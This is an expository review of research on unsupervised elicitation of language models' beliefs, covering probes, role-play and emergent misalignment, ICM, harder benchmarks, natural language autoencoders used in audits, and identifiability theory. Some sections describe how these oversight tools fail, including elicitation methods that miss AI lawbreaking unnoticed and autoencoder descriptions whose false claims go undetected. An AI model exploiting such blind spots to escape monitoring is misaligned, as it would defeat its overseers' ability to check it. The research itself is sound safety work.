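More recent work looks inside networks for the difference the CCS critics asked about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment with stories in which a character has a false belief. In the standard example, Maxi leaves chocolate in the blue cupboard and someone moves it to the green one while he is away. Linear probes on two models with about 7 billion weights each could separately read where Maxi thinks the chocolate is and where it really is. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' answers, including on tasks the probes were not trained on.

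This shows that the two views are distinct but not how the model separates them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this with short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of a model's activations from one text into another to see how the answer changed.

They found that the model uses the same small set of directions to hold both the colour Anna believes and the real one. An intervention trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, with 87 to 95% of its usual effect in three models. The model separates the two at the end of the question, where another set of directions selects which colour it retrieves. Inserting the "belief" selector from an unrelated text made the model answer with Anna's colour every time, rather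 than the colour in the unrelated text. The selector for reality was separate and had little effect on questions about belief. Removing the belief selector from OLMo-2-7B reduced its correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero.

The shared storage suggests that a character's belief and a fact can look alike where the model stores them, which supports the CCS critics. But the separate selectors are an internal difference that a method for finding the model's own view could use. Labelled probes could also determine from the activations at the colour word whether the word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence.

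In these texts, though, "reality" is only what the narrator says. The model has no opinion about the colour of an imaginary cup, and the narrator could be one more agent whose view the model represents. A stronger test would use facts from the model's training, with a narrator who says that Paris is in Spain and a character who disagrees. If the reality selector retrieved "Spain", it would be selecting the narrator's view. Steele and colleagues also used only a few sentence patterns and ran the interventions on models of at most 14 billion weights.

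### Whether role-play changes what a model treats as true

Smith and colleagues warn that a prompt can change what a model believes. They also note that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. It is then unclear whether the model's own view has changed or the model is only playing a role.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to investigate this. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and tested it on false claims that the character would have accepted, for example that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. They scaled the probe so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

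Prompting made the model adopt the character in every identity test but barely changed what the probe registered as true. Three kinds of further training had different effects:

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
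| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of a character's outlook and then trains it on its own reflections in that role. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, has the side effect of making it behave badly in general. The last row uses different claims from the others, and its shift comes from statements about historical atrocities, which shifted most.

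The first row fits the idea that a model can play a character without changing its own view. A labelled probe kept rating the character's beliefs as mostly false, and the model usually withdrew them when challenged, often while staying in character. The other rows show that training can also change the probe's ratings. Open Character Training produced about as much commitment as emergent misalignment with less than half the shift in the probe's ratings, so the probe and the model's behaviour give different measures of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible or likely a statement is.

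These probes were trained with labels based on modern facts. An unsupervised search of the same activations could have found a probe that tracks the character's beliefs instead, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Training also seems to blur the distinction between a model's own beliefs and those it attributes to others. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained on a person's immediate reactions picked up the wider belief behind them. When the researchers presented the same sentences as someone else's thoughts, between half and four-fifths of this effect remained. The models' judgements about other people changed along with their judgements about themselves. These results suggest that a model can take on a view by learning to represent it as someone else's, though the tests covered personal judgements, which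 may be easier to shift than well-established facts.

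## Tests of newer elicitation methods

Since 2023, researchers have tried to fix CCS by removing distracting features before training the probe. They have also tried using the whole model to judge answers instead of a single direction in its activations. Some of these methods score almost as well as training on correct labels, but mostly on datasets where truth is easy to find. Results are less good on datasets built to be difficult.

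### Normalising within clusters

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, changed only the normalisation step of CCS. Their method has three steps:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair. Features that differ between the two texts, such as the attached answer, mostly cancel out. Features that both texts share, such as the planted word "Banana", remain.
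2. Group these averages with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the texts with one answer and the texts with the other answer separately, then train CCS or PCA as usual.

This works because "Banana" misleads the probe through its XOR with the attached answer. Among the "Banana" pairs, that XOR is the same for every text with the answer "positive", so subtracting the cluster's average removes it. Whether the answer is correct still varies from review to review, so the subtraction doesn't remove that information.

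Laurito and colleagues repeated the 2023 distractor experiments on Mistral-7B, a much smaller model than Chinchilla. These are the average accuracies on film reviews, in per cent:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

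The gains over ordinary CCS are large, but the clustered probes were not always more accurate than the model's direct answers. When asked directly about reviews without a planted word, Mistral-7B classified 86% correctly, more than either clustered probe did with the word present. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, only 59% of its direct answers were correct, and the clustered CCS probes did better.

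The method also risks removing truth along with the distraction. A review's sentiment is the same whichever answer the researcher attaches, so it is a shared feature too and remains after the averaging. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, the correct answer would be the same throughout each cluster, and normalisation would remove truth too. The scores suggest that this mostly didn't happen. Laurito and colleagues assume that the averages contain no information about the answer, and say this assumption may need more investigation.

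Cluster normalisation made almost no difference to how much CCS's accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with a prompt about a careful professor, and clustering changed each figure by at most one percentage point. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from a simulated agent's.

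They also couldn't reproduce the result of the experiment in which Alice avoids the answer "company". None of their CCS probes' predictions matched her habit, even with ordinary normalisation. They think the most likely reason is that a model of this size doesn't represent her habit as strongly as the correct choice.

### Checking a probe against opposite statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) keeps the CCS probe and adds two measures of its consistency. These measures are meant to evaluate the probe, not to make it more accurate.

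Their method, polarity-aware CCS, starts from a safe statement and a harmful one on the same subject, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Attaching "Yes" and "No" to each gives four texts. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $h_+$ and $h_-$ its outputs for the harmful one. The contradiction index is

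$$\text{CI} = s_+ h_+ + s_- h_-$$

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar consistency is

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_+ - h_-)^2 + (s_- - h_+)^2\right] \cdot \text{sign}(s_+ - h_+) \cdot \text{sign}(h_- - s_-)$$

The squared terms are small when the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. The signs make the result negative when the probe prefers the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other ending. An ideal probe scores zero on both measures.

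Neither measure depends on which statement the probe favours. In an example from the paper, a probe that clearly endorses the safe statement has a PC of 0.001 and a CI of 0.17, while one that clearly endorses the harmful statement has a PC of 0.003 and a CI of 0.20. More generally, a probe scores a perfect zero on both measures if it follows any labelling that gives the two statements opposite values. The measures can therefore detect an inconsistent probe, but they do not resolve the ambiguity of Theorem 1.

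Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.27 and CI by 0.32 on average, while switching from negated pairs to rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The measures therefore respond to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word. However, a feature for what is socially acceptable to say would respond to "not" in the same way, so the control doesn't show that the probes follow what the model takes to be true. The comparison also left out results with accuracy below 62.5%, and measuring accuracy requires labels.

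### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues gave up the probe altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another, then trains the model on those labels. It looks for the labelled dataset $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D)$$

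Here $x_i$ is a claim, such as a question with a proposed answer, and $y_i$ is its label, "True" or "False". $P$ is the probability the pretrained model assigns to this label given all the other labelled claims in its prompt. $I(D)$ is the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other, and $\alpha$, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that lying is more harmless than honesty. The second pair compares writing correct code with cheating on software tests in the same way. Consistency requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. If honesty and cheating are labelled more harmless, the labels follow no single concept and are hard to predict from one another. The labels are predictable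 if they pair honesty with correct code, or lying with cheating, but the model assigns the first of these labellings a higher probability because it has learned what "harmless" means. The wording of the task therefore helps determine which side is "True", which CCS leaves open.

Nobody could try every labelling of 2,000 claims, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds more probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, ICM accepts a 5-point drop with a probability of 61% at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth, so early mistakes are easy to undo.

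Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion weights for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. GSM8K asks whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, TruthfulQA whether an answer repeats a misconception, and Alpaca which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Task | CCS | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels |
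|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The reference labels are the correct answers for the first two tasks and the judgements of single human annotators for Alpaca. Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people do badly. Human annotators were right 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, almost the same as a model trained on the correct labels. ICM can therefore find an ability that human labels would have hidden.

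In a further test, ICM's labels gave better results than labels with the same number of errors in random places. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. This is some evidence that ICM finds a concept the model already has, but the concept could still be what most people believe.

### What ICM cannot find

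Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. To simulate a person who loves poems about the sun, they counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because this preference is unrelated to how the model judges poems. They conclude that the method can elicit only concepts that are salient to the model.

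In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary, Wen, Ankner and colleagues add that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because many labelled examples have to fit into one prompt. A later version avoids this by training the model on some of the labels and using it to predict the rest. Wen and colleagues used that version to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, though it did worse on mathematics and code.

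*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* helps explain why salience matters so much, because it treats ICM as a way to prefer labels that are already probable under the pretrained model. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the mistaken labels will also be probable and will predict one another well.

### How much simpler methods achieve

High scores on these benchmarks were easier to reach than they seemed. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the answers, but the examples make the task and the expected format clearer to the model.

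They then used what they call bootstrapping, where the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next, and removed contradictions between rounds. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Most of ICM's success on these tasks therefore doesn't depend on optimising how well the labels predict one another, although bootstrapping may indirectly improve how well they do so.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the correct labels leak into the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency rule required two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels matched. For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, this means London, Rome and Moscow must be either all right or all wrong. They can't all be right, so the model can work out that they are all wrong without knowing anything about cities. The leak probably explains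 only part of the result, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule.

ICM was also difficult to reproduce. With the official code and settings, the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled 256 examples. Someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop it. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, accuracy rose by around 10 points with correct labels, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

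### Harder datasets for newer methods

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks have three convenient properties. No feature is more salient than truth, the two answers are about equally common, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested the following methods on pretrained Llama 3.1 models, which had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning:

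| Method | How it judges a statement |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Compares the model's probabilities for the two possible answers |
| Random examples | Does the same after examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapping | Does the same after examples the model labelled in an earlier round |
| Random probe | Uses a random direction in the activations |
| CCS and PCA | Use the direction each method finds in the unlabelled data |
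| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a probe trained with labels on which of two numbers is larger |

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping in place of ICM, which takes much more compute. For comparison, they also used prompts and probes with correct labels for the difficult task itself. They helped the unsupervised probes slightly by using the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K and choosing the better of each probe's two readings.

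In their first group of tests, Canavan and colleagues used the 8-billion-weight model and added a feature to GSM8K prompts. Each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution, and the model had to judge which was better. When the prompt also said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. These results fit the idea that more salient features reduce accuracy more, but they inferred salience from the loss of accuracy and didn't measure it separately. Cluster normalisation had worked well against Alice's opinion but didn't help appreciably against the professor's.

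The planted professor is still artificial, so another test used text with natural distractions. It drew on the LIAR dataset of political statements, which are labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods mostly classified statements by political leaning. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles described below still followed political leaning more closely than correctness. This may be partly because a small model doesn't know whether many of these claims are true.

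A test on comments from a news site gave a similar result. The prompt was to identify sexually explicit comments, but nearly all the methods tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely. Only bootstrapping classified the comments by sexual explicitness, as instructed.

### Training sets with few examples of one answer

An unlabelled dataset may contain far more of one answer than the other without its users knowing. In principle, this imbalance should make CCS fail. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every text that says "True" is false and every text that says "False" is true, so subtracting the average activation for each word should remove the difference between true and false texts along with the difference between the two words.

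The results on GSM8K only partly agree with this. CCS and PCA did much worse than on a balanced set when every solution was correct, as expected, but they did as well or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising and don't explain it. The model may represent some wrong solutions as more plausible than others, which would leave a difference for the probes to detect, but this doesn't explain why the results differ for correct solutions.

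A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malicious software. Genuine attacks are rare, so besides a training set that was 50% safe, the test included sets that were 99% and 100% safe. No method that used either of these unbalanced sets exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe used none of the three sets and learned only from comparisons of numbers. It still reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-weight model, but scored 0.67 with the smaller one.

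*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, adds that the unsupervised methods already did poorly on the balanced set because of features such as answer length. Imbalance is therefore only part of the problem here.

### Confidence where there is no fact

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between. If $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics and $P$ for the scores on politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the relative confidence is

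$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if every political claim gets the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods stayed below 0.6, even with the 70-billion-parameter model. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means the variance of the political scores is two thirds that of the mathematics scores.

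The methods failed in different ways. Some of the unsupervised methods, including CCS, mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping ranked the mathematics solutions well but marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. This failure would be hard to notice, because the method's good record on mathematics gives people a reason to trust it on politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing such different kinds of text is unrealistic and makes the first failure more likely.

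### Ensembles and easy labelled data

Canavan and colleagues tried two partial remedies. The first was to combine many directions, in the hope that at least one followed truth. They took 128 or 256 random probes or principal components and combined them one at a time. If a new one agreed with the combination so far on more than half of the examples, they added its scores, and otherwise they subtracted them. This stops the probes from cancelling out, but if most of them follow political leaning, the combination will too.

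The second remedy adds easy questions with known answers. One version trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones. Another version weights each member of an ensemble by how well it does on the easy questions. Under the weighting used, a member with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at chance.

Both remedies helped in some cases, but no version did well on all the tests. The PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity in the news comments. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM itself, methods that retrain the model, or models that deliberately resist elicitation.

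Canavan and colleagues warn above all that such failures may go unnoticed. People most need unsupervised methods when they have no correct answers, but without those answers they can't measure a method's accuracy. Suppose a company uses one to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. The method might score very well on school mathematics but miss every real case, and the company might find out only after serious harm. They therefore want researchers to evaluate new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in real use.

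### Descriptions that reconstruct without being true

A natural language autoencoder, the kind of system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude Opus 4.6, describes activations in words. It has two parts. A verbaliser turns an activation vector $h$ into an English description $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into a vector. Training lowers the loss

$$1 - \cos\left(h,\, R(z)\right)$$

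so a description is good if it lets the reconstructor recover the direction of the original vector. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that this need not reward true descriptions over false ones. The loss compares a description with one activation and never with a rival description of the same activation. A false detail therefore costs nothing unless it makes the reconstruction worse.

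Denamganaï tested one released system, which describes activations from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and uses a reconstructor to turn descriptions back into vectors. The test gave the reconstructor two candidate descriptions of an activation and counted which one produced a vector closer to the original activation. When the wrong candidate described a different conversation, the correct description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons, over 40 conversations. When the wrong candidate was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the unaltered description produced the closer vector only 60.2% of the time. This figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8% includes chance (50%).

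The reason is that changing one claim increased the reconstruction's error, measured as the angle between vectors, by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of another conversation by 23.86 degrees. In this system, a true description in new words therefore increased the error more than a false one in nearly the same words. The reconstruction error still weakly favored true claims. Denamganaï had predicted that fluent false claims would be harder to reject than mechanical word swaps, but the swaps were rejected at about chance, between 48% and 51%, compared with 60.2% for the fluent claims.

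The experiment treats the system's original description as true, although such systems are known to make up details. It tests only claims about what the conversation contained, which anyone could check by reading it, and not claims about what the model plans or intends. Because the reconstructor judges the descriptions, the result is better evidence about what training rewards than about how people would judge them. A person can easily see that a description says "trademark" and not "copyright", but can't tell from the description alone which word is correct.

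The general claim is still a conjecture. Denamganaï proposes that a system with the lowest possible loss can identify activations perfectly and yet reveal almost nothing about which description is true. One version sets a limit on how often the true description wins:

$$\text{success rate} \leq \frac{1}{2} + \frac{C L w}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of the wording that changes, $L$ is how strongly the reconstruction can respond to such a change, $\sigma$ is the random variation between conversations, and $C$ is a constant. For a one-word change, $w$ is about 0.02, so the limit is close to chance unless $L$ is large compared with $\sigma$. The strongest version of the conjecture is that nearly all the best systems would fail in this way. Denamganaï expects this version to be false, because a detail that strongly affects the activation would also affect the loss. A second conjecture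 is that if rewording barely changes the scores, unfamiliar wording can't explain the failure on false claims. The paper proves neither conjecture.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, more directly supports the claim about training. They started one system from plausible descriptions and another from implausible ones, then trained both to reconstruct activations. The two reconstructed them almost equally well, accounting for 70% and 68% of the variation, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first system's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. Denamganaï suggests adding a term to the loss that rewards true descriptions over false ones. Training with this term would require descriptions already known to be true or false.

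## Assumptions that make latent factors identifiable

Known answers can remove an ambiguity, but researchers working on disentangled representations found several ways to do so with less information. The impossibility theorem depends on a rotation that mixes the factors but leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged. Each result below adds an observation or a restriction that such a rotation would violate.

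### An observed variable that changes the factors

Hyvarinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proposed recording an auxiliary variable $u$, such as the time of measurement, with each data point. The distributions of the factors must vary with $u$, and the factors must be independent of each other at any fixed value of $u$.

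Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built this idea into a VAE. An ordinary VAE assumes the same Gaussian distribution for the factors everywhere. Their identifiable VAE lets it depend on $u$:

$$p(\mathbf{z} \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\right)$$

Each of the $n$ factors has $k$ statistics $T_{ij}$, such as $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. The weights $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ set how much each statistic counts at a given $u$. $Q_i$ is a fixed base function, and $Z_i$ is a normalising constant. A Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both change with $u$ has $k = 2$. If its mean stays at zero and only its variance changes, $k = 1$ and the statistic is $z_i^2$.

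Their supplement uses two Gaussian factors with mean zero and variances $u$ and $u^2$. This is what a 45-degree rotation does to them in three settings:

| Setting | Variances of the factors | Variances after rotation | Correlation after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u=1$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| $u=2$ | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 0.33 |
| $u=4$ | 4 and 16 | 10 and 10 | 0.60 |

In the first setting the cloud of points is round, so the rotated coordinates are just as independent as the true factors. In the second setting the cloud is an ellipse, and the same rotation makes the coordinates correlated. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the covariance is

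$$(\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2)\,\sin\theta\cos\theta$$

When the variances differ, this is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, which just swap the factors or flip their signs. The variances have to change by different proportions, because if both had doubled, the cloud would still be round and every rotation would still fit.

Two settings are enough here if the mixing is linear. They are not enough for nonlinear mixing, and the reason explains the main condition of the theorem. From the data, we can work out how much more common any given picture is at $u=2$ than at $u=1$. The mixing function is the same in both settings, so it cancels out of this ratio, which depends only on the factors:

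$$\log\frac{p(\mathbf{z} \mid u=2)}{p(\mathbf{z} \mid u=1)} = \tfrac{1}{4}z_1^2 + \tfrac{3}{8}z_2^2 + \text{constant}$$

The ratio determines which ellipse the point $(z_1, z_2)$ lies on, but not where on the ellipse it is. A nonlinear function can slide all the points around their ellipses, at suitable speeds, without changing the distribution in either setting. The third setting gives another equation, with $\tfrac{3}{8}z_1^2 + \tfrac{15}{32}z_2^2$ on the right. Together the two equations determine $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$, but not the signs of $z_1$ and $z_2$.

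In general there are $nk$ unknown statistics, so we need $nk$ equations, and one further value of $u$ as the baseline. That makes $nk+1$ values. The changes must also be varied enough for the equations to be independent, which means that the matrix

$$\mathbf{L} = \left(\lambda(u_1)-\lambda(u_0),\;\dots,\;\lambda(u_{nk})-\lambda(u_0)\right)$$

must be invertible. Ten Gaussian factors with changing means and variances would need 21 values of $u$.

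In practice the variances are also unknown, so the equations determine the statistics only up to an invertible linear map. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, for smooth mixing functions, this map can only reorder the factors and transform each one separately, provided each factor has at least two statistics or a single one that both rises and falls, like $z^2$.

They also prove that this last step fails for Gaussian factors if only the means change. A round Gaussian stays round when rotated, so rotating the factors gives another model of the same form, with rotated means. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes the identifiable VAE in this form, with a fixed variance and a mean that depends on the auxiliary variable, so that model needs a further assumption to separate its factors.

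Researchers can count how many values of $u$ they have and see whether the data change with $u$, but they can't directly check that the hidden factors are independent at each value. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls this assumption restrictive because it excludes factors that depend on each other. In a corrigendum, Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the result covers discrete data, which would have included text.

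### Pairs that share some factors

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) showed in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that pairs of pictures that share some of their factors can replace the auxiliary variable. For example, between two neighbouring frames of a video, a robot arm may have moved one joint and kept the others still. In their model, the first picture is generated from factors $\mathbf{z}$. The second keeps a random subset $S$ of those factors and resamples the other $k$.

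Their theorem needs unlimited pairs, continuous and independent factors with identical distributions, a smooth and reversible mixing function, and a known, fixed $k$. Nobody has to know which factors changed. For every factor $i$, there must also be some chance that two pairs have only that factor in common among the ones they keep:

$$P(S \cap S' = \{i\}) > 0$$

This excludes a case in which, say, an object's position and brightness always change together, because no pair could then separate them.

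If every pair differs in exactly one factor, the rotated coordinates from the earlier example can't be the factors, because moving the disc sideways changed both of them. The pairs still don't determine the order or scale of the factors, so a method could recover the square of the brightness instead of the brightness.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) studied pairs for which people know how the two items compare on one factor. For example, it is easier to collect photographs of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. People can also rank two pictures by one factor without measuring it.

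In practice $k$ is usually unknown and varies from pair to pair, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it during training. For each coordinate, they measure the distance between the encoder's outputs for the two pictures. They treat a coordinate as shared if its distance is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest distances, and replace its two outputs with their average. With distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the midpoint is 1.55, so the first two coordinates count as shared.

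The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs from five datasets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The models trained on pairs were clearly better disentangled, and they remained competitive even when the researchers used the true factors to pick the best unsupervised models. Training on pairs also largely solved the problem of choosing a model without labels, because low reconstruction error on the pairs was a useful guide to which models were good. The method worked better when fewer factors changed within a pair.

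An older method, which must be told which factors changed within each pair, did worse when the researchers named only one of several that had changed. Locatello and colleagues made all the pairs themselves from known factors, whereas nobody can count the factors that changed between two frames of ordinary video. They acknowledge that their theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice.

### Interventions on single factors

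Sometimes researchers can change a system but can't observe the same case before and after. For example, measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so biologists compare groups of cells that received different treatments to see how the whole distribution of gene activity shifts.

An intervention that affects a single factor can rule out the rotation that made the identifiable VAE fail. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors both have variance 1, and a treatment raises the mean of one of them by 2. After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate rises by 1.41 and the other falls by 1.41. The two coordinates are still independent, so a test of independence can't detect the rotation. But if we know that the treatment affected only one factor, we can reject the rotated version. The single-cell model uses a looser form of this assumption, in which each treatment changes only a few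 of the factors.

Results of this kind usually don't determine the order or scale of the factors, and they can't separate two factors that every treatment changes together. They can also need a lot of data. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that most such guarantees require about as many different settings as the system has latent dimensions. Biologists also know which treatment they gave a cell, but not how many latent factors it changed.

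### Restricting how the factors combine

Another approach uses no extra observations and restricts the mixing function instead. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues assume that the factors form several Gaussian clusters and that the mixing function is an invertible neural network with leaky ReLU units, which makes it piecewise linear. They prove that the data then determine the mixing function and the distribution of the factors up to a linear transformation, even if the cluster each data point belongs to is unobserved.

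A function made of flat pieces can't reproduce the smooth bending that makes the cloud round in the impossibility theorem, so only linear ambiguity remains. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Kivva and colleagues reduce this to the order, scale and zero point of the factors. The clusters can serve as the settings in the table above, which suggests how this is possible. If the factors are independent within each cluster and each factor's variance changes by a different ratio between two clusters, no rotation that mixes the factors keeps them independent in both.

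A good fit to the data would not confirm these assumptions. Kivva and colleagues point out that their models can approximate a very wide range of distributions, which makes the result broadly applicable. But a model that flexible could also fit data that arose in some other way.

The mixing can also be sparse, meaning that each observed number depends on only some of the factors. If an object's colour affected only the left half of a picture and its size only the right half, a rotation of the two factors would make every pixel depend on both. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 theorem by Moran and colleagues, which shows that sparsity can make the factors identifiable up to order and scale even when the mixing is nonlinear. Sparse mixing is plausible for some measurements, but much less so for a language model's activations, where each number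 usually depends on many concepts.

### Identifying only the wanted concepts

A language model may represent thousands of concepts, of which a researcher may care about only five, so Rajendran and colleagues don't try to recover the whole latent space. They treat a concept as a direction $\mathbf{a}$ in that space, so that $\langle\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{z}\rangle$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an example.

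Their data consist of one general collection and several filtered ones. For pictures, someone might keep only the ones with a dark red object. The filter is imprecise, and they assume that its errors are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. If $p_b$ is the distribution after filtering for strength $b$, then

$$\log\frac{p_b(\mathbf{z})}{p(\mathbf{z})} = -\frac{\left(\langle\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{z}\rangle - b\right)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

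The mixing function cancels out, as in the identifiable VAE. The ratio depends on only one direction, so a rotation that blends this concept with another doesn't fit the ratio. With a single filtered collection, we can't tell whether an example's $\langle\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{z}\rangle$ is above or below $b$. We can tell with a second collection that has a different $b$, because subtracting one parabola from the other leaves a linear function of $\langle\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{z}\rangle$.

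For one concept, this takes two filtered collections and the general one. For $n$ concepts, Rajendran and colleagues prove that $n+2$ collections are typically enough, if the filters are varied and, for any two concepts, some collection is filtered for one and not the other. Five concepts need only 7 collections, even if the latent space has 1,000 dimensions. The proof technique used for the identifiable VAE would need 11. The result fixes each concept's values up to order, scale and a constant shift, but does not cover the rest of the space.

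On artificial data with two to four concepts in three to eight latent dimensions, the method recovered concepts that had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones.

Their experiment on a language model doesn't test the theorem. It assumes that the model already represents truth linearly and that its training data were diverse enough, then uses labelled pairs of true and false answers to find a direction for steering. Adding such directions to LLaMA 7B changed its accuracy on TruthfulQA as follows:

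| Direction added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 |
| Random | 25.8 |
| CCS | 26.2 |
| Weights of a labelled probe | 27.0 |
| Average difference between true and false answers | 28.8 |
| Differences weighted by similarity to the question | 29.5 |

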